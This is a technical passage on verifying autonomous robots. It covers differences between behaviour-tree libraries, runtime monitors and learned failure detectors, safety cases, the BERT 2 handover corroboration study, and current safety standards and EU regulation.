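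Generated code may still differ from the model, because the developers had not proved the generator correct. They recorded runs of the generated program and used FDR to confirm that the model allows them, which is good evidence only for those runs. The generator also handled just one state machine at a time, so it could not have produced code for the parcel robot's separate lid and driving machines.

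Engineers must also write the functions that connect the program to the sensors and motors. The proof shows that the software calls the "stop" function when a command arrives, but not how soon the wheels stop, because the model assumes that the function takes negligible time.

BehaVerify can generate Python code from a verified behaviour tree, and such code has run on underwater vehicles and quadcopters. It also generates a Haskell program, which Serbinowska and colleagues use for differential testing, comparing its behaviour with that of the Python code and the nuXmv model. A difference means at least one of the three is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness, because BehaVerify produces all three from one internal description of the tree. If it parsed the user's file incorrectly, the same mistake would appear in each.

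### The same tree in a different library

A team may verify a tree with one tool and run it with a library that has different rules. Even the names are confusing. Ghiorzi, Henkel and colleagues (2024), in *Execution Semantics of Behavior Trees in Robotics Applications*, compared the names in Colledanchise and Ögren's textbook with those in BehaviorTree.CPP. The last column adds PyTrees, where memory is a setting:

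| What the node does after a child returns running | Textbook | BehaviorTree.CPP | PyTrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts again from the first child | Sequence | ReactiveSequence | Sequence, memory off |
| Resumes at the running child | Sequence with memory | Sequence | Sequence, memory on |

BehaviorTree.CPP also has a SequenceWithMemory node, which differs from the textbook's sequence with memory and matches no other node there. The library's plain sequence does not tick earlier children again while a later one is running (Faconti, 2025, *sequence_node.h File Reference*).

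Published descriptions of PyTrees disagree about whether its sequences have memory. Filippone and colleagues report that its nodes restart, and Serbinowska and colleagues equate its sequence with ReactiveSequence. But according to *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021), the library had only sequences with memory at the time. The library's documentation explains much of the disagreement. In version 2.1 of py_trees, sequences have memory unless the programmer turns it off, while the version 2.4 documentation presents nodes with and without memory as equally available. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore has to check the library version and the setting of each node.

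Libraries can also differ in whether an interruption clears a node's memory. Suppose "deliver parcel" is a sequence with memory, and the robot is waiting at the office for someone to take the parcel when it has to leave to recharge. If the interruption clears the memory, the robot drives back to the office after recharging. If it doesn't, the sequence resumes at the waiting step, and the robot waits for the recipient at the charging station.

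In the textbook, the node keeps its stored position until the whole sequence succeeds or fails. Serbinowska and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this rule is not standard, since a sequence can lose its position when a parallel node above it finishes first. In the code that Ghiorzi and colleagues propose as a precise definition, halting the sequence leaves its stored position unchanged.

Halting causes another difference between model and robot. When a restarting sequence switches to an earlier action, it starts that action before halting the old one, so both can briefly run at once. Ghiorzi and colleagues leave this problem open. ReactiveSequence has a setting, off by default, that raises an error when several children are running (Faconti, 2025). The tree also cannot respond to anything else until the halted action stops, so a slow halt delays the next check for people.

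A few tests with dummy conditions and actions will show which rules a library follows:

- Put "path clear?" and a long-running action under a sequence, and make the condition false on the second tick. A restarting sequence stops the action, while one with memory lets it continue.
- Interrupt a sequence with memory from higher up in the tree, then let it run again and record which child receives the first tick. Repeat the test with a child that fails.
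- Give a parallel node three children, two of which must succeed, and make one fail. The node should still return running if the other two are. Ghiorzi and colleagues' code does this, but their written description would make the node fail, so reading documentation is not enough.
- Record when each action starts and stops, and look for overlaps.

The team can then take runs of the verified model and replay them in the library, supplying the same condition and action results and comparing every node's response with the model's at each tick. Counterexamples from earlier, faulty versions of the tree are especially useful because they test unusual sequences of events. The team needs to repeat the tests after every library update.

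### Turning a formula into a monitor

A robot whose code matches the model exactly can still encounter conditions the model left out. A runtime monitor reads the robot's states or events as they occur and checks them against a property. Software can build the monitor from a temporal formula, much as a model checker builds an automaton, but the monitor checks only the current run.

For the warehouse robot's safety property, G(stopped → X ¬moving), the monitor needs to remember one fact, whether the robot was stopped at the previous step:

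| Previous step | Robot now stopped | Robot now waiting | Robot now moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopped | Remember the stop | No change | No change |
| Stopped | Keep remembering it | Forget the stop | Report a violation |

A reported violation is final, because nothing the robot does can undo it. But the monitor can never confirm that the property holds for the whole run, since the robot might still violate it later.

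No finite run can refute the liveness property G(waiting → F moving), because a waiting robot may still move later, and no finite run can confirm it either. A team can add a deadline, such as moving within 60 seconds, to turn the requirement into a safety property that a monitor can check with a timer.

Serbinowska and colleagues say that BehaVerify's monitors can detect liveness violations. To do this, a monitor needs information beyond the steps it observes, such as a deadline or a model that rules out recovery. For example, the model of the drone with the slightly inaccurate neural network implies that if the drone stays in place for one tick with an unchanged goal, it will never move again.

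Monitors can also check whether the assumptions behind a proof hold while the robot runs. For the robots in earlier sections, these assumptions include the longest time a tick may take, how much charge a metre of driving uses and whether a drone's battery can recover in flight. An alarm means that the proof no longer covers this run, though the robot may still be behaving safely. A monitor is also limited by its inputs, so one that uses the same person detector as the robot will miss the same people.

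### Monitoring a driving controller

The October 2026 study of Autoware, the open-source driving platform, tested this combination of proof and monitoring on a large existing program. Ishii's verified model allows any steering and acceleration commands that meet certain constraints, rather than reproducing the steering and speed code line by line. For instance, the target point must lie close to the arc the car is steering along, and the car must have enough distance left to reach the target speed. The proof therefore applies to Autoware whenever its commands meet the constraints, regardless of how it calculates those commands.

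To find out how often that happens, Ishii modified Autoware to record its target points and commands, and set up 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. Each task ran in a simple simulator and in AWSIM, which models the car's physics in more detail. A script then divided the drives into overlapping stretches, each ending when the car reached or passed its target point. With permitted errors of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed, the results were:

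| Outcome of a stretch | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Did not meet the model's starting conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Met the constraints and reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Met the constraints but missed the target | 0% | 0% |
| Broke a constraint but reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Broke a constraint and missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

No stretch that met the constraints missed its target, at these or any other tested settings. This result adds to Ishii's proof, which shows that *some* series of commands takes the modelled car to its target, but not that Autoware chooses such a series. The evidence that it does comes from the simulated drives, which include more than 2,200 stretches in the simple simulator alone, although overlapping stretches are not independent tests.

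When a stretch of driving raised an alarm by breaking a constraint, the car missed its target in 84% of cases in the simple simulator and 90% in AWSIM. Tightening the position limit to 5 centimetres reduced the share of stretches that met the constraints and reached the target to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM, so the proof covered less of the driving.

These figures leave out seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no logs because planning or control failed. Ishii also excluded stretches whose recordings did not extend to the target, which may have removed some misses. The script analysed the drives afterwards, so the study does not show whether an alarm would have come early enough to help. The study also did not cover collisions, and a car can follow its planned path accurately and still hit an obstacle that the planner overlooked.

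### Proving the monitor itself

Ishii wrote the monitoring script by hand, and a mistake in it could hide a violation. Rashid (2026), in *LEANSAFEHRC*, addresses this problem with a monitor for robots that work beside people. It is written in Lean, so the definitions that run are the same ones that the proofs are about. The monitor classifies each situation and selects a response:

| Risk | Typical cause | Selected action |
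|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody is close and all readings are within limits | Continue |
| Warning | Someone is within the warning distance, or the robot is too fast | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Someone is within the stopping distance, or contact force is too high | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop |

A separate policy lists the actions allowed at each level. At the danger level, for example, it allows a protective or emergency stop but forbids continuing or merely slowing down. The main theorem, published in November 2026, is that the monitor never picks an action its policy forbids. Rashid also proved that the robot continues at full speed only when the assessed risk is "safe", and that the monitor always picks the mildest permitted action.

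These theorems are correct but modest, since a person could check a policy with four risk levels and four actions by hand. More importantly, all three would remain true if the monitor classified every situation as safe, because they relate the action to the *assessed* risk. The classifier's definition determines how readings map to risk, and Rashid checked it on seven example situations, including excessive force and an emergency signal. The theorems also hold for any thresholds, even if someone enters a stopping distance larger than the warning distance by mistake.

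The proofs do not cover the sensors. If the scanner reports two metres when a person is half a metre away, the monitor can select "continue" without violating any theorem. The situation record has no field for the age of a reading, so the monitor would treat a frozen sensor's last value as current. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensor data. The proofs remove one source of error, a faulty mapping from risk to action, but the team is still responsible for the choice of thresholds and the quality of the readings.

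### Learned failure detectors

LeanSafeHRC can monitor distance and force when a vision-language-action model controls the robot, but these measurements do not show whether the robot is failing at its task. The model has no readable steps to compare with a formula, so researchers train detectors to recognise failure.

In *Progress Probes P²*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear function, called a probe, to estimate task progress from the internal activity of π0.5, a vision-language-action model. They trained it on successful runs labelled with the fraction of time remaining. Suppose a task usually takes 20 seconds. After 10 seconds, 50% of the time should remain. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the robot is behind by 30 percentage points, and the monitor raises an alarm if this gap exceeds its threshold.

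In simulation, with the threshold set so that 5% of successful runs triggered a false alarm, the probe had detected 19% of failures by halfway through a run and 64% by the end. Detectors that also learned from failed runs reached 72% to 77%. The probe has the advantage of needing no examples of failure and almost no computing time. But it detects failures by delay, so it could miss a robot that knocks over a glass while staying on schedule.

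False alarms matter more when failures are rare. If a robot performs 200 tasks a day and fails at ten of them, these rates would give about six correct alarms and ten false ones.

On a real arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how well the probe ranked failed moments above successful ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The probe averaged 0.78 over six tasks but scored only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans. The researchers suggest that spilled beans are too small to change the model's internal activity much. However, the probe scored 0.84 on the same task when it was trained only on other tasks. Neither figure is reliable, because each task had only ten failed runs.

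In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to stop bad actions before the robot carries them out. Their network scores each series of five actions, and the policy generates another series if the score is too low. The network detected 98% of invalid actions in a test set and wrongly rejected 4.9% of valid ones. Actions counted as invalid if another learned network predicted that they would lead to poor results, so these figures do not measure how many accidents the system would prevent.

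The effect on complete tasks was much smaller. In simulation, the average success rate rose from 30.8% to 37.6%, and the average time per step rose from about 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. The gain was small partly because the network can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. If it rejects all of them, the robot carries out the one with the best predicted result. The system also skips the check for the first 20 steps of every task. The method provides no guarantees about any action, although Sun and colleagues call it runtime verification.

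A learned detector can still be useful where nobody can write a formula, such as for recognising a badly folded towel. It should supplement a monitor that checks distance, speed and force, because its measured detection rate may not hold for new objects, lighting or tasks.

### What the robot should do when a monitor fires

Stopping is usually the right response for a delivery robot in a corridor, but it is wrong for a drone in flight, and a dressing robot that freezes with someone's arm in a sleeve may trap them. The team therefore needs to use the hazard analysis to choose a fallback for each stage of the task. The drone could land, and the dressing robot could relax its grip and call a carer.

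The fallback must not depend on the component that has failed. If the alarm concerns the positioning system, driving back to the charging station is a poor choice. The monitor also needs to raise an alarm when its input stops arriving.

An alarm has to come early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the delivery robot travels at 1 metre per second, needs 0.3 seconds to detect a person and start braking, and slows by 1 metre per second every second. It covers 0.3 metres before braking and 0.5 metres while braking, and stops after 1.3 seconds. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 1.95 metres in that time, so the stopping threshold must be at least 2.75 metres. If the robot travels at 0.3 metres per second, about one metre is enough. This is a good reason for the robot to slow down at a warning distance, before it has to stop.

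The robot should also respond more strongly to more reliable alarms. A broken distance limit justifies an immediate protective stop. A progress probe that raises an alarm in one of every 20 successful runs is better used to pause the task and have an operator check, because frequent emergency stops would tempt people to switch the detector off. When Pre-VLA's network rejects every proposed action, a robot that can safely pause should do so instead of carrying out the least bad one.

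The robot also needs a rule for when to restart after a stop. Rashid's monitor assesses each situation separately, so it selects "continue" as soon as the readings return to normal. If a person's hand is trapped and the force reading briefly drops, the arm could start moving again. The controller should keep the arm stopped until someone resets it, as the warehouse robot does.

All of this belongs in the behavioural model. For the delivery robot, the designer can add an alarm that may occur at any tick, put the fallback in the highest-priority branch, and check that no other movement continues after the alarm is raised. The alarm's log then helps the designer decide what to repair. In the Autoware study, some recorded accelerations reached 2.5 metres per second squared, above the limit of 1.5 that Ishii had set in the monitoring script. If an engineer considers such accelerations acceptable,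 they can raise the limit and run the monitoring again without a new proof, because the proof does not depend on that value. If not, the software needs correcting.

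## Using verification as evidence for safety approval

A proof, a monitor and a log of successful test runs each cover part of a robot's behaviour, but the people who approve the robot have to judge all of it. To do so, they can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the robot is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place.

In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues point out that certification is a legal rather than a scientific judgement. An independent body decides that a system complies with the rules. A certified robot may still hurt someone, but the remaining risk is legally acceptable.

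### A short safety case

Suppose a team wants to claim that its parcel robot is safe enough to deliver on one office floor, during working hours, at up to 1 metre per second. A full safety case would have a branch for every danger in the hazard analysis. The branch for driving into a person could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that links the evidence to the real robot |
|---|---|---|
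| The robot chooses to stand still whenever its software reports a person within 2.75 metres | Model checking of the behaviour tree | The robot's library follows the same rules as the model, and every tick is short |
| The software reports people in time, and the brakes work | 3,000 staged approaches without a late or missed stop | The approaches are independent and resemble those in the office |
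| The robot stops if its ticks run late or its scanner falls silent | Tests of a runtime monitor with deliberate faults | The monitor keeps working when the main software fails |
| Reviewers would notice a dangerous change to the tree | A study in which 29 readers all found a planted fault | Future reviewers and faults resemble those in the study |

The first two rows both depend on the condition "path clear?". The model checker assumes its value is correct, and the staged approaches measure how often it is. Both rows therefore need to use the same detection distance. If the proof assumed a longer distance but the test engineers counted a detection at 2 metres as a success, the robot could still hit someone even if the proof and the tests were each sound.

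The table shows that even after 3,000 approaches without a failure, the robot could still fail as often as once in 1,000 approaches. For a robot that stops for 200 people a day, that is about one failure every five days, and a better proof about the tree would not reduce this risk. The team could add a separate scanner that cuts the motor power when something comes close. If the scanner also fails once in 1,000 approaches, independently of the main system, both would fail together about once in 5,000 days. But the team would have to assume that independence, and a dark coat that absorbs light could make both systems miss the same person.

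Assumptions can also stop being true after approval. Fisher and colleagues propose extracting them from the safety case and turning them into runtime monitors. For example, if a sensor should report 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, the robot can conclude that the sensor is faulty. They expect engineers to write these monitors by hand at first, because safety cases are long, informal documents that software cannot easily interpret.

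### Corroborative verification: the handover study

A safety case must also give reasons to trust its evidence. The model may contain a mistake, the simulator may get friction wrong, and the physical tests may be too few. In corroborative verification, a team examines the same requirement with several methods and investigates every disagreement. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western et al., 2016) applies this approach to BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body that hands a person parts for assembling a table.

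The robot, BERT 2, picks up the part, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person looks at the part, takes hold of it and pulls gently. BERT 2 should let go only if its sensors confirm the person's gaze, the pull and the position of the hand. The researchers required at least 95% of handovers to succeed for factory use and at least 60% for laboratory use.

They started with model checking in PRISM, assuming that the person always does the right thing and that each sensor reading is correct 95% of the time. They then ran the robot's real control code in a simulator. Finally, ten volunteers each practised until they had succeeded three times in a row, then received ten handovers.

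| Method | First success rate | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 99.9995% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80% of 100 runs | 87.8% of 500 runs |
| Physical handovers | 88% of 100 | No change |

The simulation showed that the robot could drop the part, a possibility the model had left out. To find out how often this happens in practice, the researchers had BERT 2 pick up and carry a part 100 times before recruiting volunteers. It dropped the part three times, so the simulator's 20% drop rate was far too high. In the handovers with volunteers, seven of the 12 failures occurred because the robot did not register the pull, three because it lost track of the hand's position and two because it dropped the part.

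Webster and colleagues then gave the simulated objects more realistic weights and materials, allowed gentler pulls and added tracking errors. Correcting the PRISM model took more thought. When they entered the measured sensor errors, the result stayed near 100%, because the modelled robot could read each sensor again and again until all three readings were right. The measured rates described whole handovers, so the researchers allowed only one reading per handover. They also added dropped parts and a software crash that had occurred in one of the 500 simulations. The result is now almost a hand calculation:

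(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

The pull and position errors have 98 as their denominator because two handovers had already failed when the robot dropped the part.

This final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula mostly multiplies the results of the 100 physical handovers back together and the researchers had tuned the simulator to the same results. Predicting the success rate for new volunteers and then measuring it would be a more demanding test. The disagreements were more useful because they revealed the dropped parts, the mistake about repeated readings and a crash that never appeared in the physical trials.

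The conclusion about the two requirements is sound for users like these. The robot succeeded 88 times in 100, which gives a 95% interval of about 80% to 94%, so it meets the laboratory requirement but not the factory one. The interval is slightly too narrow because one volunteer accounted for four of the 12 failures.

Coverage of the other requirements was less balanced. BERT 2 was supposed to start at restricted speed, but it moved too fast in 20 of 98 physical trials and 63 of 500 simulations. The PRISM model could not reveal this because it did not include speed.

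The requirement that the robot never let go when the person isn't ready matters more for safety. PRISM calculated a probability of 1 that it holds, but the researchers had assumed that every person is ready and that no sensor ever wrongly reports readiness. Everyone in the physical trials was ready too. The simulations covered the requirement 53 times without a failure, but the check relied on the robot's own sensors to determine readiness. The three methods therefore produced very little evidence about whether a sensor error could make the robot let go too early. Webster and colleagues do not claim corroboration for this requirement, but someone reading a safety case quickly could easily see three passes and infer it.

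### What current rules ask for

Safety standards are voluntary in principle. In the EU, however, authorities presume that a machine built to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements which that standard covers, so most manufacturers follow one. The main rules differ in which robots they cover and how finished they are:

| Rule | Robots covered | Status in late 2026 | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
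| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their workplaces | Current edition from 2025 | Not required |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry and medicine | 2014 edition under replacement | Not required |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots on industrial sites | Draft | Not mentioned in ISO's summary |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Left to the manufacturer |
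| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly vehicles | Third edition, from 2023 | Left to the developer, who must write a safety case |

Formal methods enter the safety approval of industrial and service robots mainly through the general standards for safety-related control systems. IEC 61508, the broadest of these, recommends formal proof of software at its middle safety levels and highly recommends it only at the top level, level 4. IEC 62061, its counterpart for machinery, only goes up to level 3. TÜV Rheinland, a testing company, evaluates robots' safety-related control systems against ISO 10218, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. A manufacturer can submit a model-checking result as evidence for this evaluation, but can also gain approval without one.

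The parcel robot would come under ISO 13482. The second edition of this standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval when ISO last updated its public entry, in or before June 2026. It may have been published since, because the testing company Intertek advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. Manufacturers should check which edition applies before they base a safety case on it.

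**Balancing and humanoid robots.** A robot on two legs can fall over when it loses power, so an emergency response that cuts the power may create a new danger. According to BSI, the British standards body, existing standards leave a gap because ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 does not apply in industry. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. It covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not apply to a humanoid in a home or a shop.

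China is moving towards mandatory rules. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). From 3 to 9 December it is consulting on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones on mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethics, according to 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The planned ethics standard would require a robot to keep reminding people that it is a robot and to carry a unique code that nobody can alter. The standards have not been written, so it is not yet settled what evidence a manufacturer would need.

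**The EU Machinery Regulation.** *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* replaces the Machinery Directive. Its requirements for control systems specify outcomes but not how to verify them. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and an autonomous machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that the data remain available for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate clearly to operators what it is going to do and why. A readable behavioural model with a log of its decisions would help meet several of these requirements.

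Some of the requirements resemble temporal-logic properties, but translating them requires care. For example, after an emergency stop, releasing the button must only permit a restart, not cause one. The warehouse robot in the first section provably never goes straight from stopped to moving, but after a reset it goes to waiting and then drives off by itself as soon as the path is clear. If the reset in the model is just the release of the button, the robot arguably breaks the rule even though the proof is correct. A better property would be that after an emergency stop, the robot does not move until someone gives a separate start command.

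An outside body must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning". The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so a manufacturer whose network stops learning before sale should ask early whether the term covers it.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act that applies directly to products. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation itself still applies from January 2027, as EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational safety, confirms.

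### Measuring transparency with IEEE 7001

The duty to explain a robot's actions "in a comprehensible manner" is hard to test as it stands. IEEE 7001, published in 2022, offers a scale. It distinguishes five groups who need different information about an autonomous system:

- users, from beginners to experts
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certification agencies
- incident investigators
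- lawyers and other expert advisers in legal proceedings

For each group, the standard defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5. A robot's score can differ between groups. For example, a robot with a thorough event recorder but no display might score well for investigators and badly for bystanders.

For users, level 1 means accessible documentation of how the system works, and level 2 adds interactive training material. At level 3, a user can ask for a brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done. At level 4, a user can also ask what it would do in a given situation.

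Level 3 is easy to test on the parcel robot. A tester steps into its path, presses the "why?" button and checks that it promptly gives a reason, such as "a person is in my path". The tester should also compare the reason with the log of the behaviour tree, because a fluent explanation can be false. If the robot reports a person in its path when it stopped because of a low battery, it has the required function but misleads its users.

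The levels describe what information the system provides, so a high score does not show that people understand it. Testing their understanding requires a reader study. Someone also has to decide which level is enough for a given robot, since a toy and a hospital robot need different levels.

### Objections to using proofs as evidence

Formal verification is slow and labour-intensive. Two researchers spent ten weeks formalising the dressing robot's requirements, and checking one platoon vehicle took about 12 hours. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that corroboration requires extra modelling, but argue that easier methods show where more demanding tests are worthwhile. For example, the simulated drops led them to test the gripper before recruiting volunteers.

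Testing also takes a long time. Each simulated handover took about 69 seconds, so the three million failure-free runs needed to support a failure rate of one in a million would take one computer more than six years. PRISM built the final model in about a minute and checked each property in less than a minute. This comparison is fair only for decision logic, because someone still has to measure how often a real gripper slips. None of the studies described so far compares the full cost of approval with and without formal methods, so it is unknown how much money these methods save, if any.

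**Too few people have the skills for formal verification.** There is some evidence that compliance experts are scarce in general. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), European manufacturers asked for more time to recruit and train them, especially in small firms. The request concerns cybersecurity, and the manufacturers have an interest in delay, but formal verification needs even rarer skills. Tools such as FRET and BehaVerify reduce the need for these skills by generating formulas and models automatically, but somebody still has to notice, for example, that "reset" might mean only releasing a button.

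A program checks the steps of a proof, so regulators, who cannot judge those themselves, only have to judge the property, the model and the assumptions. This resembles the work they already do on test plans. Aviation has a precedent in DO-333, a 2011 supplement to its software standard, which describes how formal analysis can replace some tests and what the applicant must justify.

The objection is still reasonable, because the capture-the-flag players often approved formulas that permitted a loss. Whether safety assessors would do better is unknown. A manufacturer can make their job easier by stating each property in plain English and supplying the files needed to repeat the check. It can also include a deliberately broken version of the model, so that assessors can confirm that the check fails when it should.

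**A narrow proof creates false confidence.** In the handover study, if the researchers had stopped after their first PRISM result, they would have wrongly reported that the robot easily met the 95% requirement. They address this risk by comparing methods, which exposed the error in this case.

Comparison cannot expose an error that all the methods share. The PRISM model, the final simulations and the physical trials all assumed a cooperative person who knew what to do. Under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers must also consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and they can easily foresee that someone might grab the part too early or look away. Webster and colleagues say that they restricted the study to typical use and could use their methods to explore other behaviour. A manufacturer seeking approval would have to explore that behaviour, starting with a model in which the person can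 do the wrong thing at any step.
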